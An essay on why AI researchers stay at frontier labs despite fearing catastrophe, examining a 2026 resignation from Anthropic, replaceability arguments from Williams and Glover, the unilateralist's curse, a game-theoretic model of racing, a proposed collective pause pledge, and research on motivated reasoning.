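On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing capabilities research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and called on other staff to rethink their work.

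According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon also said that his former colleagues see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports him saying that Anthropic in particular was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible company.

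Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment team, which tries to ensure AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but he said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also stayed in his job, although he called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post.

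Some people thought these fears were insincere, in which case the researchers' decision to go on would need no explanation. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people dismissed it as a blunder or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But a company trying to attract investors would have little reason to announce that it has no plan for controlling its product, even if it might well exaggerate the product's power. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press and expressed them more freely in private.

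Coxon and Hubinger could have agreed on every fact and principle and still made opposite choices about staying, because their jobs differed. If AI is likely to be catastrophic, a person who makes it more powerful has a stronger reason to stop, while a person who makes it safer has a stronger reason to continue. The Next Web overlooks this difference when it treats the two as having considered the same argument for staying, which one rejected and the other accepted.

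Nanda, for example, entered the field because of the danger from AI, not despite it. He had been considering quantitative finance, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that helped him find an internship. He was sceptical of arguments based on the distant future but came to think that the risk from AI was urgent enough for safety research to be a good way of saving lives today.

Unlike most firefighters, safety researchers may work for a company that helps create the danger they are trying to reduce. Their methods may make its models easier to sell, and a respected safety team may lead people to trust the company more than they should. Mrinank Sharma, another safety researcher, left Anthropic earlier in 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", according to Gizmodo. He blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, so his departure is weak evidence about whether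 safety researchers should stay.

### Joining a company that might destroy the world

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years writing about the risks of AI for the funder Open Philanthropy, has given the most detailed defence of working at a frontier company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, explained why he was taking a job helping to decide what character and values Claude should have.

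He accepts nearly everything a critic of Anthropic might say. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits and says Anthropic could play an important part in the disaster. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. He suggests that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learn more about safety.

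Carlsmith argues that the only viable justification left is that someone else will develop superintelligence anyway. He would prefer that governments and companies make sure nobody develops it until doing so is much safer. He does not think Anthropic should stop alone in the meantime, although he can imagine a time when it should.

He then argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading AI company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as testing safety methods on the most advanced models, providing credible evidence of danger, setting a good example for the industry and supporting regulation. When he imagines a world without Anthropic, he feels worse about that world. But he adds that one must also consider what all its employees would be doing instead, and he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

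Carlsmith's decision does not depend on this conclusion, because he also thinks people can do good work inside a harmful organisation. He says employees should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful organisation is usually harmful. But there can be exceptions, and he believes some of the safety researchers he knows have such jobs.

One reader replied that Carlsmith's essay reads like a complete justification for not joining Anthropic. That is unfair to the essay's logic, since a person can consistently believe that an industry should not exist and that it needs careful people while it does. The argument is weaker on the facts, because it relies partly on Anthropic doing the right thing when that is expensive, and Carlsmith is wary of stories in which the company makes large commercial sacrifices. According to The Jerusalem Post, Rosie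 Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found before she left in 2024 that it was becoming harder to shape the technology's direction from inside.

Carlsmith also expresses interest in the problem in his essay, though not as a justification. He describes his new task as a technical and philosophical challenge without precedent in human history, and admits that part of him is excited. In a footnote, his example of a bad argument for building superintelligence is that other people will do it anyway and "I want to be part of the action".

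### Sorting the reasons

The reasons fall into seven groups, and most of them support either safety research or capabilities research much better than the other.

| Reason | Who has given it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the problem | Hinton in 2015; Bengio, about his earlier work | Explains both kinds of work, justifies neither on its own |
| Expected benefits | Hassabis; Bengio before 2023 | Mainly capabilities research |
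| Better us than someone worse | Anthropic, according to Coxon | Mainly capabilities research |
| Influence from inside | Carlsmith | Mainly safety research |
| Safety work on frontier models | Carlsmith | Safety research |
| Competition | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | A company's decision to continue |
| Pay and equity | Hinton, about others; Carlsmith, in part | Explains both kinds of work |

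The most traditional reason is the expected benefits, and it is a very good one if the risk is small. If the risk is large, the benefits only justify building advanced AI at some point. A cure for cancer would be just as valuable if it came from a safer system several years later, except to the patients who died in the meantime. Anyone who wants to continue at full speed because of the benefits has to argue that those deaths, or some other harm from waiting, outweigh the extra safety.

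People can sincerely believe that their own company is the most responsible and still cause trouble, because several companies can believe this at once. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

Competition is the reason people now give most openly. In a post about Coxon's resignation, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. Marks stays at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely.

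*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026, gives the same explanation, that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the press reported (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement therefore represents some of the most senior people in capabilities research as well as the safety teams.

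The statement's signatories call for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not for anyone to use them yet, and none of them commits to stopping work. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone.

The statement is still some evidence against curiosity as the main motive. People who keep going only because their competitors do should want someone to slow everyone down, while people who mainly love the work should not, because slower progress would mean fewer discoveries. But even a curious researcher could ask for a way to slow progress that might one day be useful, since asking would barely affect their current work.

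Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post published. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Taken literally, his statement allows OpenAI to keep scaling at maximum speed for a short time.

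The American government has not been eager to act either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Researchers who say that only governments can stop the race give themselves a reason to continue, as do officials who say that only China can, though either group may be right.

### Money and standing

People mostly mention pay when they explain somebody else's conduct. Coxon gave some up when he left Anthropic after four months, because employees there must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI from his previous job. Money did not keep him at Anthropic, but it may keep others.

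Carlsmith worried in his essay that owning shares would make him less willing to push for anything that hurt the company. When a reader asked why he would then accept them, he said he would take them for now and might give them up later. He wanted them partly so that he could donate, but also for his own security and freedom and to help his family. He also planned to live so that he could afford to leave.

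An Anthropic employee who joined that discussion said that shares hardly influenced their decisions, and that friends and colleagues, a stable and prestigious job, and the sense of being in the know were stronger pressures. Another reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, which is a fair point but applies to curiosity as much as to money.

Companies can also reward capabilities work with praise. Current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind said in video interviews that AI companies celebrated people who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post. A researcher who enjoys building models and wins his colleagues' admiration for it may sincerely think he does it only out of interest.

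### Researchers who see little danger

Many AI researchers do not need any of these reasons. The Next Web notes that some put the risk of extinction at effectively zero because they do not think the field is heading towards the kind of machine that could cause it. If they are right about the risk, their continuing to work on AI needs no special explanation. If they are sincere but wrong, they have misjudged AI, and curiosity may have played no part in the mistake.

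Bengio lists the arguments that persuaded him before 2023, which he says were still common in the field when he wrote. He believed that human-level AI was a long way off and that existing systems were too incompetent to threaten anyone. He also believed that society would enjoy large benefits long before the danger arrived, and that it was hard to design safety measures for machines nobody could yet describe. These arguments were reasonable, though AI progress since then has weakened most of them.

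Other sceptics dispute what the systems are. In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Hinton's claim that researchers are creating new beings, and said they were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. Some of it might, but a system does not need to be a being or have experiences to break into a computer network.

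Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, holds a position in between. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically different goals by default. According to Wiblin, Shah works on the problem because he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a great deal of effort.

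Opinion may also differ between companies. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks that fears like Coxon's are common at Anthropic, less common at OpenAI and not very common at DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NDTV. This is one person's impression, but worried people might plausibly prefer to work for the company with the most cautious reputation. If so, a sample of Anthropic's researchers would give too high an estimate of how many people in the industry believe that they are doing something dangerous.

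Some researchers may ignore the risk because, as scientists, they are used to not asserting what they cannot prove. That habit is careful in research but may be reckless when they have to decide what to do. Bengio gives the example of Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939, when Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

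### What is left for curiosity to explain

The decision to continue is hardest to explain among capabilities researchers who believe their work could end in catastrophe. Researchers who see little risk have no conflict, and many safety researchers took the job because of the danger. The worried capabilities researchers who are still at work have also said the least about their reasons. Coxon was leaving when he described his colleagues' motives, Marks does safety research, and the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are short and mostly about policy.

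Curiosity is largely missing from these explanations, but researchers would probably leave it out even if it were important. Hinton could admit in 2015 that discovery was too sweet, because he thought the harm was half a century away. A chief scientist who has just warned the public about losing control of AI can hardly add that the work is too interesting to give up. Competition is a much easier motive to admit, since it makes the researcher sound responsible and puts the blame on somebody else.

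Competition can explain why Anthropic or OpenAI does not stop, because a company that stopped might lose its place to a rival. But a single researcher can resign without stopping the company, as Coxon did. To justify staying, the researcher has to add that a replacement would do the same work or do it less carefully. Even if that is true, it shows only that staying does little harm, and does not explain why anyone would want to stay. That wish must come from something else, such as pay, friends, prestige, a hope of doing good or interest in the work.

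These motives are very hard to separate because the same few companies offer the highest pay, the most admired colleagues and the most exciting problems. Stern could estimate what biologists gave up for scientific freedom by comparing the several job offers each had received. A similar study of AI researchers would need people who had given up one of these attractions for another.

There is some reason to think that curiosity seldom decides whether researchers go on. AI safety also has fascinating problems, so a worried researcher can change direction without being bored, much as Sakharov said he could have found another physics problem to amuse him. Bengio changed course without giving up science. Coxon, who left the industry altogether, had put three years into the work, while Bengio had put in nearly forty. That difference probably affects self-image more than curiosity.

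Curiosity seems to explain best why people entered the field and why they thought so little about its dangers while human-level AI looked remote. It probably explains less about why they stay once they think the chance of catastrophe is 10% or more. The researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cannot say that their little goals kept them from thinking about the future of humanity. If interest in the work keeps some of them there, they are more like the people who knew the odds of getting an electric shock and took the risk to learn a magician's secret.

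## Is "if I don't, someone else will" a good reason?

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence now is that someone else will build it anyway, and Hinton consoled himself with a similar thought about work he had already done. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that one's own work does no harm because someone else would do it anyway. Its steps are easier to judge one at a time:

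1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do it about as soon, as well and as carefully as I would, so the harm will be the same either way.
3. I do wrong by contributing to a harm only if there would have been less harm without me.
4. So I do nothing wrong by taking the work.

The first two steps are claims about facts, such as who else has applied for the job. The third is a moral principle, and people who think only outcomes matter are likely to accept it. The conclusion is only that I may do the work. In a bolder version, I ought to take the job because my replacement would be more reckless than I am. That is roughly what Coxon said Anthropic believes about its rivals.

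### A chemist who needs a job

The philosopher Bernard Williams built an example around the bolder version. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

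George says he opposes such research. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George takes the job. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal. He wants George partly because that man's zeal alarms him.

A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, would say George should obviously accept. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He also argues that utilitarians can't avoid it by counting George's misery at doing work he hates. If taking the job really is best, George's guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and it would be odd to let a mistaken feeling decide the matter. George also isn't prominent enough for his choice to influence many other chemists.

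Williams objects that if only outcomes count, George is as responsible for what the zealous chemist does after George refuses as for what he would have done himself. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. People also have commitments, projects they take so seriously that their lives are partly about them, and opposing chemical warfare may be one of George's. To expect him to drop it because another man's ambitions have changed which choice has the best outcome is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

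Integrity is not always a sufficient reason to refuse. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and if he refuses, soldiers will kill all twenty. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. An AI researcher who believes he is helping to prevent extinction could say that he is in Jim's position, not George's. But Jim can see the captives and the soldiers, while the researcher is guessing about the danger and about what others will do if he refuses.

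Integrity is also an awkward basis for restraint in general. Williams lists a career and "one's own genius" alongside moral causes as things a person can be committed to. A physicist who has built his life around a technically sweet problem has such a commitment, and giving it up might alienate him from himself just as much. Williams explains why George may refuse the job, but his argument gives a researcher without George's convictions no reason to refuse.

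### Bandits and beans

Someone who cares only about outcomes needs a different answer to the argument, and Jonathan Glover looked for one in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He considers a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did not research chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover warns that if this excuse works, it is hard to think of an evil job it would not cover, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer.

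People easily confuse making very little difference with making none. Glover's example of the bandits shows what is wrong with dismissing very small differences. One hundred hungry bandits raid a village where 100 unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they plan another raid, but now they worry about whether it is wrong. Each bowl holds 100 beans and nobody would miss the pleasure of a single bean, so this time every bandit takes one bean from each bowl. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

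The villagers have again lost their lunches, and each bandit has eaten 100 beans, the equivalent of one lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for that much harm. Under what he calls the principle of divisibility, if 100 acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. Philosophers disagree about why harms too small to notice should count. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that they do, but finds Derek Parfit's three main arguments for counting them highly questionable.

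The principle is a reply to the researcher who says that one person among thousands hardly matters, but not to the replaceability argument. Suppose that if one bandit had stayed at home, the other 99 would have eaten the beans he took. The villagers would have gone hungry with or without him, so assigning him a share of the harm doesn't show that he made anything worse.

Glover therefore treats the replacement argument separately. He rejects the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how "that" is described. A fair description would be "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take." If everyone did only that, the outcome would be no worse, so asking about everyone leads to the same answer as asking about this one scientist.

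Glover thinks the scientist's excuse often fails because of the other effects of his choice. If he refuses, he can look for more useful work, whereas the person he would displace by taking the job may not care whether his own work is useful. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among his colleagues and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to lie constantly, and people find it hard to confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

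Some effects of this kind reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls them spirals. If one resignation, such as Coxon's, makes the next one easier, the first may do far more than remove one researcher. But nobody can tell in advance when a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

Glover accepts that these effects may sometimes favour taking the job, for example when an obscure scientist has a large family and no other prospects. If they do, he thinks we should accept the argument. That scientist is very like George, so the two philosophers disagree about a real kind of case. Glover thinks that people who keep their hands clean when doing so harms others care too much about their own virtue. He says we can admire their character and still think they made the wrong choice.

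### The value of a one-in-a-million difference

When the possible harm is human extinction, even a minute difference between a researcher and his replacement can matter a great deal. Suppose that one person's work raises the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. The expected toll, which is the number of deaths multiplied by the added chance, is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

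Parfit (1981) makes a similar point. People can perhaps ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, but most of us do not believe that a nuclear engineer should ignore the same chance of killing a million people.

Multiplying tiny chances by enormous stakes can lead to absurd results. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe a view on which a person should give up a certain 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently long life. One in a million is a million times more likely than that, so this is a smaller problem for the calculation than the fact that its one-in-a-million figure is invented, and no researcher could measure the real one.

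The same calculation can also favour staying. Suppose a researcher's work adds two in a million to the risk, and a more careless replacement would add three in a million. If she stays, the expected toll is 16,000 lives. If she leaves and the company is certain to replace her, it is 24,000, so she saves 8,000 lives by staying. But if the chance that the company replaces her is only even, the expected toll from leaving is 12,000, and she should go. With these numbers, staying is better only if the chance of a replacement is above two thirds.

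To do this calculation properly, she would have to know how likely the company is to replace her, how careless her replacement would be, and where that person would come from. If the company hired the replacement from a competitor, the competitor would be short a researcher, so her departure might slow the field even though the company had filled her position.

She also has to compare her own carefulness with the stranger's, and few people would rate themselves the more reckless. A small error in her own favour can reverse the answer, and she keeps a salary and an interesting problem if she stays. Companies also pay well for researchers who are hard to replace, and someone who accepts that pay can't also assume that her replacement would make the models just as powerful just as soon.

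### When the most optimistic group decides

The "someone else" may be another organisation rather than another applicant. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why, if enough organisations are able to start a harmful project, one of them probably will, even if they all mean well. They call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many groups can start a project alone, the group with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win an auction and pay too much.

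Suppose that a project is in fact harmful, and that each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each group has a 95% chance of getting it right, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Even if every group has excellent judgment, a project that should not go ahead probably will when many groups decide independently. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic about a project as too optimistic. Curiosity would increase the risk. If an attractive problem raises each group's chance of wrongly deciding to proceed to 10%, the chance that at least one of 20 groups goes ahead rises to about 88%.

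Real groups are not independent. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all 20 groups always judged alike, the chance that anyone went ahead would fall back to 5%, but if one group went ahead, all the others would too.

The curse seems to support the replaceability argument only in part. For any one of the 20 groups, the chance that at least one of the other 19 goes ahead is about 62%. In the remaining 38% of cases, that group's restraint would prevent the project altogether. And if a group in favour finds that the other 19 have refused, it has good reason to suspect its own estimate.

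Bostrom and colleagues offer Rotblat as a possible historical example. He noticed in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he kept quiet. Other physicists may have done the same. In the paper's account, Rotblat set off the British bomb project on his own when he confided in colleagues after war broke out.

The paper's remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to, enough to cancel the curse. One way to follow it is for the groups to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. That takes time, and the groups may not know who the others are. The information is sometimes dangerous to share, and people can still disagree after hearing everything.

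A group that cannot talk to the others can still raise its standard for going ahead, just as a sensible bidder lowers his bid. It should ask how good the project is likely to be if everyone else has judged it more harshly. In one of the paper's models, each of four groups should act only if it estimates the project's value to be above break-even by at least one standard deviation of its estimating error. Few people can make such calculations, and the value of a real project can seldom be expressed as one number.

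People can also defer to a law or a majority vote while keeping their own opinion. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because height has nothing to do with optimism. But national laws can recreate the problem among countries, so that the most permissive one decides. Votes raise the question of who should take part. If only groups able to carry out the project can vote, those that didn't prepare for it because they thought it too dangerous have no say. In AI, such a vote would leave the decision to the frontier companies, although everyone else would share the consequences.

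Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their principle. Much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among those with access to them. One critic stresses this concession in the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good by encouraging independence when scholars were too deferential, but that scientific prizes now go to whoever is first.

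Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions already control the curse in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three categories.

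### Two companies and a dangerous button

Competitors may agree that a project is harmful and still go ahead with it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would prefer that neither did. In November, the AI researcher and game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) examined the comparison in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, after hearing people at a safety event dispute it.

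Conitzer considers two players who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one, and so on. A player who starts gains 1, but each start also causes expected damage r to each player. If the risks add up, two starts cause each player expected damage of 2r. The table gives the payoffs to one player.

| Risk | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts | This player's best choice |
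|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Start |
| Adds up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Start |
| Adds up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Hold back |
| Does not add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

When the risks add together, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so a player gains by starting only if r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is positive only if r is below one half. The prisoner's dilemma therefore exists only when r is between one half and 1. If r is above 1, starting leaves a player worse off even if the rival starts, so competition is no reason to start. According to Conitzer, most people at the event would have put r well above 3/2.

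But perhaps recursive self-improvement either always destroys humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case, a player whose rival has already started adds no danger by starting too, and may as well collect the benefit. If the rival holds back, the player does best by holding back too.

Conitzer compares this to two people renting the halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, one person's candles will burn all of it down. Neither would light them if he lived there alone, but if his neighbour is lighting them anyway, each might as well enjoy his own. Conitzer thinks sensible people could get into this situation only gradually. They were used to lighting tiny candles, and then one day they could get only very large ones.

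In the house, "my neighbour will do it anyway" is a good reason if it is true. We can work out from Conitzer's payoffs how sure a player has to be. If the chance that the rival starts is q, the average loss is r × q from holding back and r − 1 from starting, so starting is better only if q is greater than (r − 1)/r. When r is 3/2, that threshold is one third, so a modest suspicion of the rival is enough. When r is 10 it is 90%, and when r is 100 it is 99%. The worse the expected disaster is compared with the benefit, the more certain a company has to be that its rival will go ahead regardless.

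The model includes only the two players. In the first row of the table both gain on balance, but everyone else bears the risk and may get none of the benefit. Nobody knows the value of r either. At the event, Conitzer's working group filled a spreadsheet with suggested conditions under which starting would make sense, from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the suggestions differed so widely because the members were imagining quite different outcomes.

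### Promising to stop if others do

The two tenants could solve their problem if each were sure the other would not light a candle. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, suggests how researchers might give one another that assurance without waiting for their employers. Each would promise to stop capabilities research for a set number of months, but only if a set number of employees at every frontier company made the same promise.

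Signatories could take leave, or turn up and work only on safety. The suggested list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A website would publish running totals without naming the companies, and would reveal the signatories' names only if the pledge took effect.

Under the pledge, nobody would have to stop alone, so it would test people's motives better than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories did not promise to stop anything. Researchers who would not stop even if their competitors did must have some other reason to continue, though it might be a respectable one, such as thinking the danger is small. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, a promise is not enough, because each signatory would still do better by carrying on while the others stopped, and only embarrassment would keep them from doing so.

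The proposal lists many obstacles and solves few of them. The organisers would first have to survey employees about what they would sign, which would probably require ethics board approval. They would then have to confirm where each person works without alerting the employer, and the author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

Signatories could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. In the United States, people on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny and consequences worse than dismissal. Others may not sign because they doubt a pause would do any good.

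There are grounds for that doubt. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff to join too. He also suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thought a walkout would still slow progress, but agreed that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major effect. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. If AI systems also take over the research, almost every researcher may be right to think that the work would go on without them.

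### The versions that survive

The replaceability argument is rarely a complete excuse. It works only if the replacement would act just as soon and do just as much harm, and when billions of lives are at stake, even very small differences between two people matter.

The bolder version is more defensible. A careful person can have a good reason to take a job that would otherwise go to someone reckless, especially if the job is to decide whether a model is safe to release. Someone with George's convictions may still refuse. The argument is much weaker for a gifted capabilities researcher, because the replacement would usually be less gifted and would make slower progress.

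Among companies, the argument is sound if the rival will go ahead regardless and a second project adds little danger. But a company that relies on this argument should want the rival to stop and accept any fair agreement that would make both stop. A company that opposes such an agreement has another reason for continuing besides competition.

The argument also becomes truer as more people believe it. If every scientist offered a dangerous job takes it because another would, then another always will. Glover worried about what would happen if people generally reasoned this way. He thought where the argument is valid, it may sometimes be better not to say so in print, and he admitted to hiding that conclusion at the end of his essay.

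## How can a researcher tell a reason from a rationalization?

"If I don't, someone else will" is sometimes true, but a researcher who wants to keep an interesting job would also like to believe it. He can't settle the matter by asking himself whether he is sincere, because people usually believe their own rationalizations. Psychologists and economists have found better ways to check, mostly by studying people not involved in dangerous research, such as coffee drinkers and students playing litigants.

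### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they can't, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

Bias comes in when people search their memories for facts and principles that support the conclusion they want. They don't notice that a different wish would have brought different ones to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, even if every memory is accurate. She feels objective because she has checked her belief against real evidence.

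Kunda suggests that wanting a particular conclusion may affect only which question a person asks. People tend to test an idea by looking for evidence that fits it, even when they don't care about the answer. In one experiment, people asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted. Similarly, a researcher who asks "Is my work safe?" may remember different facts from one who asks "How could my work go wrong?"

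In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men's caffeine consumption made no such difference. The women who consumed a lot probably weren't doubtful just because they knew more about caffeine, since that should have affected the men too.

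In a later experiment, people read a detailed account of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Those whose habits the result threatened rated the study's methods as less sound and listed fewer strengths in them. But they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so they were biased even though they had read it carefully.

Intelligence therefore offers limited protection against rationalization. If people need a respectable argument before they can believe what they want, those who are good at building arguments may be able to believe more of what they want. This is an inference from Kunda's account, and able people may also be better at finding flaws in their own arguments. But the legal scholar Dan Kahan says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they would like its conclusion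 to be true.

### Taking a side before reading the file

George Loewenstein, who proposed the information-gap theory of curiosity, also worked with the economist Linda Babcock on a series of experiments about lawsuits. The one most relevant to scientists appeared in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor (2006) explains the experiment in a set of lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

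Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each guessed how much a judge who read the same pages had awarded, and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal fees for any delay. If they couldn't agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, while others learned only after reading it and making their guess. Those who learned their side before reading settled less often. According to Autor, the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

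Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to look for a remedy. They note that plaintiffs in the earlier experiments predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did. In the new experiment, 98 business students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and about half of them then had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

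| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Other remedies did not work. People whom Babcock and colleagues told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Having people write an essay on the other side's view also failed, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*.

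A researcher who joins an AI company and then studies the risks is much like a litigant who learned his side before reading the case. He may read the same papers an outside critic reads, but by then he has a salary, colleagues he likes and a problem he wants to solve. If he had decided before his first interview how much risk would be too much, he would at least have a threshold that the job had not influenced.

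The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters assigned the sides at random, whereas researchers choose their jobs. People who already think the danger is small are more likely to take capabilities jobs, so insiders and outsiders could disagree even if nobody were biased. Insiders may also know things that outsiders don't.

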